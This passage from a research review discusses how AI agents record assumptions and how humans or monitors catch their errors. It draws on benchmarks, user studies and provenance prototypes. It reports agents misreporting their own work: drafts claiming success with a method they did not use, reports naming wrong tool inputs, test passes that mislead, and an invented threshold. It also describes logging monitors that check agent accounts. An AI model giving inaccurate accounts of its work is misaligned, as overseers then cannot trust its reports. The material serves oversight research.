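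The samples are small too. The goal curve for tool tasks is based on 18 task-and-model pairs, so a single pair can change a score by about 0.06. Three code-repair scores in the table are higher than the score of agents that had all the information from the start, probably by chance. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found a significant benefit only for goals and constraints whose absence made the agent fail outright, and only up to 30% of the way through the work, so the later parts of the curves are only suggestive.

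They also report that the same tasks tended to benefit from early correction across models, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 in the office jobs. They conclude that the timing effects depend on the task, not the model. However, the correlation compares success scores task by task, so it would also be high if the same tasks were simply difficult for all the models.

### Whether a late correction does harm

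Gulati and colleagues state in their abstract that supplying any kind of detail after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never supplying it. If that were right, the owner who writes at 70% would have done better not to write at all.

The paper's results contradict the claim that a late correction does worse than none. In 22 comparisons between a correction at 70 or 90% and no correction, across the kinds of detail and task, the corrected agents did better in twelve, equally well in four and worse in six. Most of the six losses are tiny, such as 0.39 against 0.40 for goals in the tool tasks. The largest is 0.20, for context, where it amounts to one pair out of five. The most plausible case of real harm is inputs corrected at 90% in the tool tasks, which scored 0.25 against 0.33, but that is a difference of about two pairs in 28. None of these losses was tested for significance, because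 the test covered only improvements. According to the body of the paper, the results also do not support a drop below the baseline for constraints.

A late correction can still do harm in individual cases. The instructions for one office task, a budget report, left out that all figures had to be in thousands. Agents that learned this halfway through tried to rescale the finished figures, sometimes made rounding errors or formatted the numbers inconsistently, and ended with lower partial scores than agents that were never told the rule. The sales agent could make a similar mistake by trying to convert its finished daily totals from UTC to New York time. Daily totals don't contain the hour of each sale, so the agent has to go back to the individual orders.

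### Correcting in place or starting again

The paper describes its "action budget" as the average length of a fully informed run and uses it to set when the correction arrives. Despite the name, the paper mentions no rule that stops an agent when it reaches that number. An agent that learned at 90% of the budget that the user wanted CSV could apparently have taken the few extra steps to produce it, so a late correction need not fail for lack of remaining actions.

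The low scores for late goals therefore reflect how agents responded to a passing remark, and may understate what they could still have achieved. An agent told "by the way" near the end may patch its result when it should start over. A firmer message, such as "this changes the task, so check everything you have done", might have worked better, but the experiment used only the casual form.

A reviewer could also rerun the whole task with the missing detail in the instruction, an option the experiment left out. As long as the agent has changed nothing outside its workspace, the second run should do as well as one that had the full instruction from the start. For goals in the tool tasks, a rerun would score 0.80, compared with 0.39 for a correction at 70%, and would take at most about 20 actions. For constraints in code repairs, a rerun would raise the score only from 0.74 to 0.81, so correcting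 in place may be good enough.

In a restart, the owner needs the record to work out which sentence to add to the instruction. The record doesn't need to list which lines to change, because the agent will write new ones. An entry that names the gap and the alternatives is therefore enough, even if it doesn't explain how to reverse the choice.

If the work is still private, restarting also limits the repair to one further run. That is a small loss for a report that takes an hour, but a large one for a week's work by several agents. The new run will contain new guesses, some on points that the first run may have got right by luck.

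Gulati and colleagues also estimated how much early work a correction made useless by counting the actions before it that did not appear in a fully informed run. In the office jobs, this share rose from zero for a correction at 10% to 22% for one at 90%. In the tool tasks, it rose from 38% to 53%. The researchers treat these figures as upper limits, because exploring a database can be useful even if a better-informed agent would have skipped it. Even with a correction at 90%, a fully informed agent would also have taken about half of the early actions in the tool tasks and more than three quarters of those in the office jobs.

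### When the agents asked for themselves

In another 300 sessions on seven of the office jobs, the agents had a tool for asking the user questions, and the prompt warned them that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of its 100 sessions, with the first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 sessions, on average halfway through, and never more than once per session. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

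The abstract says that no model asks within the best period for any kind of detail, but the body places GPT-5.2's questions within the useful period for inputs. Both claims apply timing curves drawn largely from the tool tasks to office jobs, where the timing of a correction to the goal had no clear effect. The abstract also says that GPT-5.2 asks too many questions, although all of these tasks had something missing.

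Agents asked questions late in these sessions, with nearly three quarters of first questions coming between 25% and 50% of the way through. If agents notice gaps at about the same time as they ask about them, a log entry written when an agent notices a gap would also appear a quarter to half of the way through the work. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions (3% compared with 11%), though the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the lower completion rate to the questions.

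### Errors that nobody points out

Every correction in that experiment was true and reached the agent while it worked. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studies what happens when no correction comes. Its benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 programming requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, building on the code left by its earlier work. Hidden tests check the code after each request, but the agent never learns the results.

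On average, ten agents finished 51% of the chains with code that passed every test. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 came last with 39%. On average, only 39% of attempts finished without missing a request or breaking something that had worked before.

The abstract also reports that agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time, while the body gives 66 to 84% for individual requests. The lower range covers every request in the chains, whatever state the code was in, and a request counts as incomplete while a test from an earlier request still fails. One unrepaired mistake in request 5 can therefore also count against requests 6 to 20. The 95% appears to describe requests that start from sound code. This fits the paper's findings that agents completed 93 to 97% of requests on code the original developers had written, and failed 3 to 6% of requests in chains that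 had gone well so far.

Much of the gap between 95% and 51% comes from multiplying the chance of success across requests. If each of 20 requests had an independent 95% chance of success, only 36% of chains would finish without a failure, close to the 39% observed. The contrast in the abstract would appear even if mistakes never affected later work.

Comparing the same requests on different code gives better evidence that they do. After a mistake, GPT-6 Astra failed the next request 28.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% when it attempted the same requests on the developers' correct code. For Kimi K3 the figures were 25.0% and 5.6%. For Claude Fable 5 they were 21.8% and 13.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Broken code thus roughly doubled the failure rate or raised it even more. Once agents' own code had passed the tests, it was almost as good a base as the developers' code, with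 failure rates differing by an average of one percentage point.

Mistakes also tended to persist. Depending on the model, only 14 to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, and most of those repairs came within one or two requests. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but these tests mostly checked what the agents had written, not what the request asked for. A submission that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, so an owner who reads "all tests pass" in the morning learns very little about whether the report is right.

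These were undetected errors, not recorded assumptions. Three models had checked each specification until all of them agreed that it covered what the hidden tests required, so in most failures the request was clear and the code was wrong. Most often, the first failure in a chain occurred because the agent broke something unrelated to the request. Some failures did resemble interpretive choices. A model judge re-examined doubtful cases and found that in 795 of 4,787 failures, a hidden test was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it, so the agent had to settle a point that the specification left open or stated differently. In the final labelling, 19% of failures were attributed to unverified assumptions, though an earlier round had put these into a leftover category of only 4%. The labels are rough, since two judge models chose the same one in just 55% of a sample from earlier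 runs.

In one traced failure, GPT-5.6 had to extend a feature and searched the project's history for promises to earlier users that it should keep. It found that the latest commit had just added the feature, concluded that there was nothing to preserve, and redesigned it. But GPT-5.6 had written the feature itself, in request 8, to meet a specification that it no longer had. The redesign failed two tests from that request. A record of which behaviour request 8 required and which the agent had chosen itself would have helped the agent in the next conversation as well as a human reviewer.

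### What one message recovers

Cuadron and Gupta then added a minimal correction. After each failed request, they told the agent that verification had failed, but not how, and gave it one round to repair its work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across models, and for three of the ten it could have been chance. The share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked also rose, by 3 to 9 points, because the agent was changing code without knowing what was wrong with it.

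Repairing a mistake reduced later failures. In a related set of runs with five models, the next request failed 3 to 12% of the time after a repaired mistake and 23 to 31% of the time after an unrepaired one. Part of this difference may arise because mistakes that are easier to repair also do less harm. Starting a new conversation on the same code without the message brought no improvement, so the benefit came from the information in the message rather than from a fresh look at the code.

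Giving the agents more detail worked better than repeating the rejection. Repeating the bare rejection for up to eight rounds raised the share of mistakes that GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired from about 30% to between 54 and 59%, with little gain after the fourth round. Naming the failing tests once achieved as much as about three rounds of rejection. An owner who has read an entry about UTC can be even more exact by saying "days should run on New York time", which identifies the right behaviour as well as the fault. An owner who has no record to read, and only feels that January looks low, is closer to sending the bare rejection.

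Mistaken complaints did little damage. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, the work was still correct after about 98% of the needless repair rounds. When they rejected one in ten correct submissions, chain completion fell by at most two points. A reader who is unsure about an entry can therefore query it with little risk, at least when the agent can test whatever it changes in response.

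### Agents as reviewers

A second agent might be able to raise a timely objection while the owner is asleep. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge whether finished work was correct. Each model reviewed 2,180 pieces, half of them correct and half wrong. The pairs were well matched because the same model had written both the correct and the wrong response to each request. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests.

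The reviewers were right 53% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Seven reviewers accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong work. The three GPT models accepted less of it, 40 to 55%, but also rejected 41 to 58% of the correct work. The GPT models accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong work but only 37 to 52% of other models'. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 23% of the wrong versions and rejected 8% of the correct ones.

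These reviewers had a specification that described the right behaviour. A reviewing agent in the shop would have only the owner's short instruction, so it would have even less information for judging the choice of UTC. The experiment involved no human reviewers.

### Delay in human software projects

Software engineers have long believed that mistakes get much harder to fix the longer they stay in a project. Their reasoning resembles the commitment model, because one wrong sentence in the requirements can shape hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation. A widely copied chart from 1981 shows the cost of fixing a requirements error rising about fortyfold by the time users test the product.

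*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced this belief to a few old sources whose data nobody can now examine. It looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time and defects to the minute. The logs showed the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed.

Mistakes did not generally take longer to fix when the team found them later. A mistake in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to fix if the team found it when reviewing the requirements, 10 minutes in the first tests of the code, 33 minutes when combining the parts of the program, and 24 minutes in tests of the whole system. Fix times varied so much that the differences between these medians were not statistically significant. The only clear rise was for mistakes made in planning, from 8 minutes to 24. The slowest tenth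 of requirements fixes took at least 42 minutes when the team found the mistake in the first review and at least 126 minutes in system testing, a substantial threefold increase but far less than fortyfold.

For the shop owner, this weakens the assumption that every hour of delay makes a wrong guess much more expensive to repair. In the earlier cost comparison, the rework needed after someone catches the wrong guess may grow slowly while the work is still in the shop. This also fits the code repairs in the experiment by Gulati and colleagues, where late corrections kept much of their value.

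The comparison has limits. Menzies and colleagues calculated the time per defect by dividing the length of a review or test session by the number of defects found in it, so a hard problem and a spelling mistake from the same session count equally. About a quarter of the fixes concerned only comments and messages. The teams were small, typically worked for about two months, and followed a method with frequent early inspections, which removed 44% of the defects before anyone wrote code. Because the data are so noisy, finding no clear increase doesn't prove that there was none.

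The study also measures repair effort only for mistakes that somebody found and fixed. An easy repair doesn't help an owner who doesn't know that the report needs one. In the chains of Cuadron and Gupta, most failing tests never passed again because nobody told the agent that something was wrong.

The logs also end when the software reaches its users, so they don't cover fixes made after delivery. Menzies and colleagues cite estimates from engineers at Toshiba and IBM that, for large projects, fixing a defect after delivery costs more than a hundred times as much as fixing it early, but they could not check these figures. Their own data would cover an owner who corrects the time zone while the report is still on the shop's computer, but not one who corrects it after the accountant has filed the return.

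## Experiments with people: whether reviewers catch wrong assumptions

The shop owner can correct the time zone only after noticing that UTC is wrong. Several research groups have shown people an agent's plan, its list of assumptions or the record of its finished work, and counted the mistakes they caught. The participants usually knew they were supposed to check. An owner who reads "all tests pass" may not check at all, so these experiments probably overstate how many mistakes people catch in ordinary use.

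### Plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments, with 248 people recruited online. Each person worked through six everyday tasks with an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. The assistant wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one simulated action, such as buying currency.

The participants in the study by He and colleagues worked in four groups. The first could edit the plan before the assistant started, by adding, deleting, splitting or rewording steps. The second could check each action and approve it, comment on it or replace it. The third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, rated the quality of each plan themselves, and compared the results with a correct sequence of actions.

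Three of the assistant's plans were sound and three had flaws. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions under one main step. Because the assistant takes only one action per main step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained the one-action rule to participants.

The table shows the share of people who trusted each plan in the two groups that couldn't edit it, so everyone judged the same text. It also compares results when the assistant worked alone with results when people could both edit the plan and check the actions.

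| Task | Flaw in the plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, assistant alone | Correct result, person edits and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change currency | Two transactions in one step | 80–89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 79–89% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | A needless last step | 90–97% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | None | 94–97% | 95% | 82% |
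| Book flights | None | 84–87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, people in these two groups trusted 87% of the sound plans and 87% of the flawed ones, so their trust was no guide to whether a plan had a flaw. He and colleagues suspect that the plans looked right because they were clearly numbered and covered the task well. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

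The credit-card plan usually led to a correct result, so trusting it was reasonable, but the scoring counts that trust as an error and so understates how well people judged. The currency plan is a better test because it never worked unless someone changed it. At least 80% of people trusted it. According to Anthropic's figures, users of Claude Code object to plans more often, though perhaps only because they have thought of something to add.

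Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. But only 10 to 13% of those who could edit ended up with both currency transactions. They also damaged plans that had been right. In the alarm task, about 78% of results were correct in the groups that could edit the plan, compared with about 92% in the groups that couldn't. When Cuadron and Gupta wrongly rejected agents' work, the agents nearly always left it correct. Here, the participants rewrote the plan themselves, and a weak model then had to follow it.

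Checking individual actions helped most with the trip to Japan. Under the plan, the assistant was supposed to show the user several itineraries and ask them to choose. Instead, it picked the first itinerary itself, although the second matched the instruction. When nobody checked the actions, 3 to 6% of the trips were right. When people had to approve the choice on screen, this rose to 22 or 23%. Because an agent may not follow its plan, an owner who approves a plan containing the line "ask which time zone to use" can't be sure that the agent will ask.

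Neither editing plans nor checking actions made people's trust more accurate. Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking actions increased effort. Participants who did neither were the most confident. Participants who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at telling correct results from wrong ones (a correlation of about −0.2).

Most of the flaws concerned the software's rules or a failure to follow an explicit instruction, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether reviewers notice how an assistant interprets an unclear instruction. Some instructions did require interpretation; the one for booking a flight, for example, named no travel class, and the assistant booked economy. He and colleagues counted that run as correct, so the results don't show whether participants noticed the assumption. The stakes were also low, since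 the bank accounts were imaginary and each good plan or correct result earned a bonus of five pence. People would presumably read more carefully if their own money were at risk. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a better-written plan may make the remaining ones harder to spot.

### Attention after the plan

A much smaller study suggests that people pay the most attention during planning. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines, whose experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years. Each used Cline, an open-source coding agent, to write a script that finds the Excel file with a "dashboard" sheet and copies its data into a new workbook. Cline first discussed a plan, then wrote the code only after the engineer switched it to "act" mode. Afterwards, the engineers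 answered a survey without looking back at the screen.

Three of the four engineers checked the files in the folder before prompting Cline. Three read the plan and the conversation closely, while the fourth skimmed them. Once Cline was writing and running code, two looked around the room until it produced a result or asked a question. Another engineer, on seeing the output, made the comment that became the paper's title. At the end, they mostly judged the work by whether the Excel file looked right. None could say how many functions the script had, and only two could summarise what the first function did.

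Four people and one task cannot show how common this is, and a good reviewer doesn't need to know the number of functions. The timing is still a concern for assumption records, because an entry the agent writes when it finds UTC in the orders table scrolls past when the reader is least likely to see it. The engineers looked back when Cline asked a question or presented a result, so an agent would do better to repeat its entries beside the result than to leave them only in the running text.

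The instruction to "copy the values from column C to E" was also ambiguous, which Catalan and colleagues don't discuss. It could mean copying columns C, D and E, or copying the values of column C into column E. One engineer noticed that the output didn't match what he expected, and gave Cline clearer instructions until it did. The other three accepted their files. Reviewers can catch a wrong reading of the instruction by looking at the output only if they already have the right one in mind.

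### Lists that people can edit

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of an assumption list in these experiments, and one of the oldest. The researchers first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Of the 301 messages they sent, 36 corrected an assumption ChatGPT had made. The participants often had to work out the assumptions from the code, and they lost track of them as the conversation grew.

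The researchers then built two tools on GPT-4 Turbo that wrote out their assumptions. The first listed assumptions for each relevant column of the data, then a plan for the whole task, then the code. The second worked through the analysis in small steps and listed the assumptions for each step before writing the code for that step. In both tools, a person could edit an assumption and have the software redo what came after it. The researchers compared these with a third tool, modelled on ChatGPT, which listed its assumptions as fixed text and went straight on to write and run code for the whole task. To change an assumption in that tool, the person had to send another message.

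Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python used each tool for two tasks, making 108 attempts. The researchers had altered the data to put two problems in every task, and had checked that none of the tools solved any task unaided in ten runs. Some problems were much like the shop's time zone. For example, one task was to find the top-rated products "by Nivea" in a table that contained several Nivea sub-brands, so the tool had to decide whether to include those. The researchers explained the data, told participants that they were responsible for finding the mistakes, and gave a hint whenever someone declared a task finished too early.

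People felt more in control with the editable lists and found it easier to check the work and to step in when something was wrong, but they did no better on any measure the researchers could test. They needed 13 hints with the fixed list, 10 with the list by column and 8 with the step-by-step list, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average times ranged from about nine to eleven minutes. With hints, people solved all but seven of the tasks, and four of those seven were with the step-by-step list.

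The most worrying result is that analysts received those hints in 31 of the 108 attempts. Each time, a trained analyst had declared the work finished while it was still wrong, despite a warning about mistakes and a list of assumptions on the screen.

All three tools displayed assumptions, so the experiment tests whether people benefit from being able to edit a list of them, but leaves open whether they benefit from having one. People may have felt more in control with the new tools because those tools also let them edit the code, ask questions about it and explore the data in a side panel, none of which the comparison tool allowed. Kazemitabaar and colleagues say future work should measure actual control as well as the feeling of it. With 18 people, the experiment could also have missed a real drop in the number of hints.

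The participants' comments suggest how an editable list might help. One said that editing made them more critical of the assumptions, whereas with the fixed list they would "just go with it". Others found the mistake by comparing an entry with the data. In a task about television dramas with only one genre, the column tool displayed statistics beside its assumptions. One participant saw from these that some dramas had the genre "Unknown" and changed the assumption at once. Participants used the side panel to query the data 82 times, mostly to understand what it contained. In the entry about UTC, the count of January orders that would move to another day similarly gives the owner a fact to judge the choice by.

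Editing also caused trouble. When a person changed an early assumption, the software regenerated everything after it and discarded any later edits, so some participants avoided going back. Sometimes an edit seemed to have no effect. An owner who replaces "UTC" with "New York time" in such a list would therefore need to check that the totals have changed. The list by column also overwhelmed people more than the fixed list did, and one participant complained that some of its entries were irrelevant to the question.

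Several participants wanted to see a result before they dealt with any assumptions. One preferred to "look at the result first" and go back if it was nonsense. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that a tool could attempt the whole task and then let the user correct its work in detail. A similar proposal from He and colleagues is a trial run that a person inspects before deciding whether to get involved. Both proposals amount to having the tool guess and record its guesses, so that a person can correct them before anything leaves the computer.

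In *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a scientist and an agent work together in a document, alternating between planning steps and carrying them out. The scientist can therefore see the result of one step before settling the next. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Cocoa's users spent more time inspecting output than on anything else, but this doesn't show how many wrong assumptions they caught.

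### Assumptions beside finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* comes closest to the situation the owner faces in the morning. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once and tracked them using the agent's ordinary record, which contains its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots.

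One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer.

The task also left open several points that only the family could settle. Three people noticed that ticket prices varied by day. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest, and the third the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where the aquarium is. Two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

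This last assumption seems to have come from the website's layout. The aquarium's site requires residents to tick a box, and the agent consistently assumed that the family were not residents. A children's museum in the same city lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that they were residents. An assumption list would have shown the reader these opposite guesses.

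The second study compared three ways to summarise finished work. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a short text that explained the answer with links to evidence. The third combined a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. People caught 65% of the wrong answers with the checklist and assumptions, compared with 52% for the text and 39% for the flowchart. They also took longest with this summary, about nine minutes per wrong answer. But each summary was tested on a different set of tasks, which may explain some or all of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. They gave this reason most often with the flowchart, which shows little besides the process.

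Six of the twelve participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find an error. One liked that the assumptions pointed to other possible answers, whereas citations lead a reader along the path the agent took.

For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the ordinary record. Each assumption had a short explanation and icons linking to the screenshot, text or code it was based on. A count at the top showed how many assumptions there were. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The researchers wrote all of this by hand from the agent's account, so the study doesn't test whether software could do this. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the browser freely and had about five minutes per answer.

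The paper reports that 73% of judgments were correct with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display. Readers can calculate the underlying counts from these percentages and the average confidence scores.

| | Ordinary record | Requirements and assumptions added |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
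| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people catch any more wrong answers. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two right answers they would otherwise have rejected. Those who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but there were so few cases that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a large saving to a slight loss of time.

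When people missed an error, their confidence rose from just under "moderately confident" to just under "quite confident". This result is also fragile, because it comes from only 11 misses in each condition and the statistical interval barely excludes zero effect. If the effect is real, it is a serious drawback, because an owner who is more confident in the January totals has less reason to recheck them before sending them to the accountant.

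The green ticks may explain part of the false confidence, because the display ticked a requirement even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. The assumptions may also have reassured people. One participant found the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all sensible and concluded that the results were correct. But two participants who saw a very short list of assumptions suspected that it left something out.

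The experiment wasn't a fair trial of assumption lists, however, because the participants were checking answers to somebody else's questions. A benchmark had fixed the correct answers in advance, and it generally followed the easiest path through each website. For the children's museum, the price for Washington residents counted as correct, even if the participant's own family would have paid the other price. Three participants disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them for their own purposes. Several thought that such a list would be more useful in daily life than in the study. The list is mainly meant to show where the agent's interpretation differs from what the user intended, and these participants had no intention of their own to compare it with. The shop owner, who knows about the accountant and the tax return, might recognise at once that UTC is wrong.

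This result weakens the earlier cost comparison, which assumed that the owner catches six in ten wrong guesses with an entry and none without one. In this study, people caught just over half either way. An entry may save only a little time for someone who would examine the work anyway, but it would be worth much more to someone who would not otherwise check. The study cannot show how often an entry prompts a person to check, because every participant had to judge every answer.

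### Asking, recording and guessing side by side

None of these experiments compares, on the same tasks, an agent that asks questions, one that records its guesses and one that guesses silently. A study by He and colleagues varied how much people could intervene, and one by Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared fixed assumptions with editable ones. The last study of Magentic-UI comes closest to comparing a recorded guess with a silent one, but its ordinary record still described every action, and it had no condition in which the agent asked first. In the earlier aquarium study, half of the participants liked the agent's clarifying questions and wanted more of them, and two of them preferred to get all the questions in one interruption. Nobody measured whether the agent's questions led to better results than a list of its guesses would have.

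For a fair comparison, participants would need to bring tasks of their own, such as a trip they intend to take, leave the agent alone for a few hours, and come back without being told to look for mistakes. The researchers would then count the wrong choices left in the final result and the minutes each person spent on questions, reading and repairs. They would have to wait until after the review to ask what each person had wanted, because asking beforehand would reveal the gaps.

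Such an experiment would also have to be much larger than most of these. If people catch 54% of wrong choices without a list and 70% with one, researchers would need roughly 140 wrong choices in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last study of Magentic-UI had 24, and researchers would need more than 140 if each person judged several.

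## Prototype systems that structure and check the record

In the last study of Magentic-UI, the researchers wrote out the agent's assumptions by hand. An owner who runs agents every night would need software to do that. Several research prototypes try to do parts of this, but their developers have described them in much more detail than they have tested them.

### Comparing the record with what ran

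In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose the Agent Execution Record, a set of files that an agent fills in while it works. Their example is an agent that investigates database failures without supervision. One file records what triggered the investigation, who gave the agent its authority and which documents it retrieved. Another holds every version of the plan. A third records, for each step, the agent's intention, the tool call and its result, the agent's conclusion and how that conclusion changes what it does next. The verdict has its own file, which lists the steps that support it and the explanations the agent rejected.

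In the example, the agent plans to check four possible causes. At the second step it finds that one machine has stopped accepting connections, so it writes a new plan for that machine, which turns out to have run out of memory. The agent records in the new plan which step prompted it, so a reader doesn't have to search the log to see why the plan changed.

Because the agent writes these entries itself, Vispute and Kadam add three monitors that it cannot switch off. The first sits between the agent and its tools and logs each request and reply. The second logs every shell command before it runs, and the third logs every file that is created, changed or deleted. After the session, a separate program compares these logs with the agent's account to find calls that the agent omitted, invented, or reported with the wrong tool or input. The program then gives the account a fidelity score between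 0 and 1. In their own deployment, one agent reported searching the Montreal region when it had requested Ashburn.

For the shop's sales report, the comparison would work well for some entries and hardly at all for others.

| What the sales agent records | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| "I queried all orders from January." | Whether that query ran, and with which dates |
| "I looked for a company time-zone setting and found none." | Whether it searched, and where, but not whether that was the right place |
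| "I used UTC because the orders table does." | Whether it read the table before writing the query, but not whether that was the reason |
| "A business day runs from midnight to midnight UTC." | That the query uses UTC, but not whether the owner meant it |
| Nothing about time zones | No mismatch |

The last row is the most serious, because an agent that reports all its calls accurately but never mentions time zones would probably get a perfect score.

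This check mostly misses interpretive choices because they aren't events that a monitor can log. Vispute and Kadam imagine two investigations that leave identical logs. The agent runs the same test on the same machines in both, once because it is working through every layer of the system in order and once because an error message pointed there. Similarly, the sales query is the same whether the owner asked for UTC or the agent guessed it. Software could compare the query with the instruction and detect that only the query mentions a time zone. But every line of code contains details that the instruction lacks, and something would still have to pick out the few that matter to the owner.

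The record does allow one other test, which Vispute and Kadam call mock replay. A different model receives the recorded tool results and reasons through the investigation again, and the software reports where its conclusions differ. If the second model defined a business day differently, the disagreement would expose the choice. But if both models assumed UTC, the comparison would miss that assumption, a problem Richter and Papadakis found with repeated solutions from one model. The recording also has no results for queries that the first agent never ran.

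Vispute and Kadam describe an evaluation they had not yet run, in which, for example, experts would rate the stated intention of 50 sampled steps. Their only figures are storage estimates for a hypothetical ten-step investigation: 25 to 130 kilobytes for the new record and about 560 kilobytes for the usual snapshots of an agent's state. They had not tested whether the record helps anyone find a mistake.

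### Refusing actions that come without a reason

Another way to get more entries is to block the agent from acting until it writes them. One experimental coding agent can't run a shell command until it has given a reason of at least 20 characters and chosen one of seven purposes, such as gathering information, making a lasting change or testing a hypothesis. If it is testing a hypothesis, the reason must state the hypothesis and what would refute it. File edits need a reason but not a purpose type.

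The software can catch some contradictions by itself, such as a command that is labeled as only gathering information but deletes a file, and a reader can catch others. In one trial, a weaker model had to repair a script that counted distinct customers, and it wrote in one of its stated reasons that the answer should be four. According to the script's documentation, the count should have covered all orders, which made the answer seven. Anyone reading the reasons could have spotted this error before the final check failed. The demonstrations so far consist of only a few runs on small tasks.

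For the sales query, the agent could write "Create the query for the daily totals that the owner asked for." This is true and long enough, but a reviewer couldn't learn from it which time zone the agent used. A required field for anything the instruction left open would help more, but an agent that hadn't noticed the missing time zone would enter "nothing".

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026), by the IdeaHorizon team, describes AFS, a system of agents for scientific projects that run for tens of hours. An early version had a compulsory field for the numerical threshold that would refute each hypothesis. For a historical topic with nothing to measure, the model invented a threshold, under which a gap of 30 years weakened the hypothesis and a gap of 20 years refuted it. The team concluded that "a gate that asks for a form produces the form". AFS now requires a source for each numerical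 threshold and accepts a condition in words when there is no such source.

Hard checks can also stall the work. An earlier AFS configuration ended an agent's run if it failed certain quality checks. In 324 transcripts, the team found 87 sequences of such failures, and the agent later passed the check in only 11. An overnight agent that can't satisfy its record-keeping rules might likewise leave the owner without a report or a useful entry.

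### Questions that a person can answer hours later

AFS also gives questions a fixed structure. Each one contains the decision it belongs to, a set of choices with descriptions, a recommendation and the facts that support it. A question about the time zone would list UTC and New York time, with a recommendation for one of them and a note that 212 January orders would move to another day. An owner who returns after eight hours could answer without working out what the agent had been doing.

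AFS derives an identifier from the decision and its choices. If the agent changes the choices before a person answers, the identifier changes too, and AFS rejects any answer to the old version. It accepts a selected option, the option's number or its exact label, but not a partial label.

Before waiting for a person's answer, AFS saves the conversation and the state of the files, so the answer always refers to work that still exists, even if the computer restarts. If a helper agent asks the question, it pauses, then the agent that called it pauses, and so on up the chain, so the question reaches a person unchanged. The drawback is that every agent in the chain has to wait, whereas work can continue with commercial question queues.

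In its most autonomous setting, AFS approves everything itself except high-risk actions and requests for permission. The time zone would probably fall under neither exception, so AFS would choose it itself. If AFS stored the question and the option it chose, that record would serve as an assumption entry, just as an unanswered timed question could in Claude Code or Codex.

The IdeaHorizon team reports no benchmark and no comparison with simpler agents, but it describes a case in which human review changed the result. AFS ran unattended overnight to estimate the temperature at which a standard model of a magnet loses its magnetism, a value physicists know exactly. AFS had frozen its plan in advance. The plan specified a weighted fit to the data and counted an estimate within two standard errors of the exact value as a success. AFS's first draft reported success and described the weighted fit,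 but its estimate came from an unweighted fit, which was 1.17 standard errors from the exact value. The weighted estimate was 2.8 standard errors away. Four rounds of automatic review missed the discrepancy before a person caught it. AFS then redrew the figure and reversed its conclusion.

Here the person could compare the draft with the frozen plan, which also recorded a choice made before the agent knew which method would succeed. AFS must give a reason for changing a frozen plan, and the software works out the differences itself instead of relying on the agent's summary. This record-keeping is slow. In a later, smaller run of the same problem, securing the evidence, reviewing and coordinating took nearly half of the 131 minutes.

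### Showing what the agent decided against

*Atlas* draws on interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents, all of whom had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One had discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 items instead of 2,000. Another complained that an agent would pick one of five possible approaches without saying that it had made a choice.

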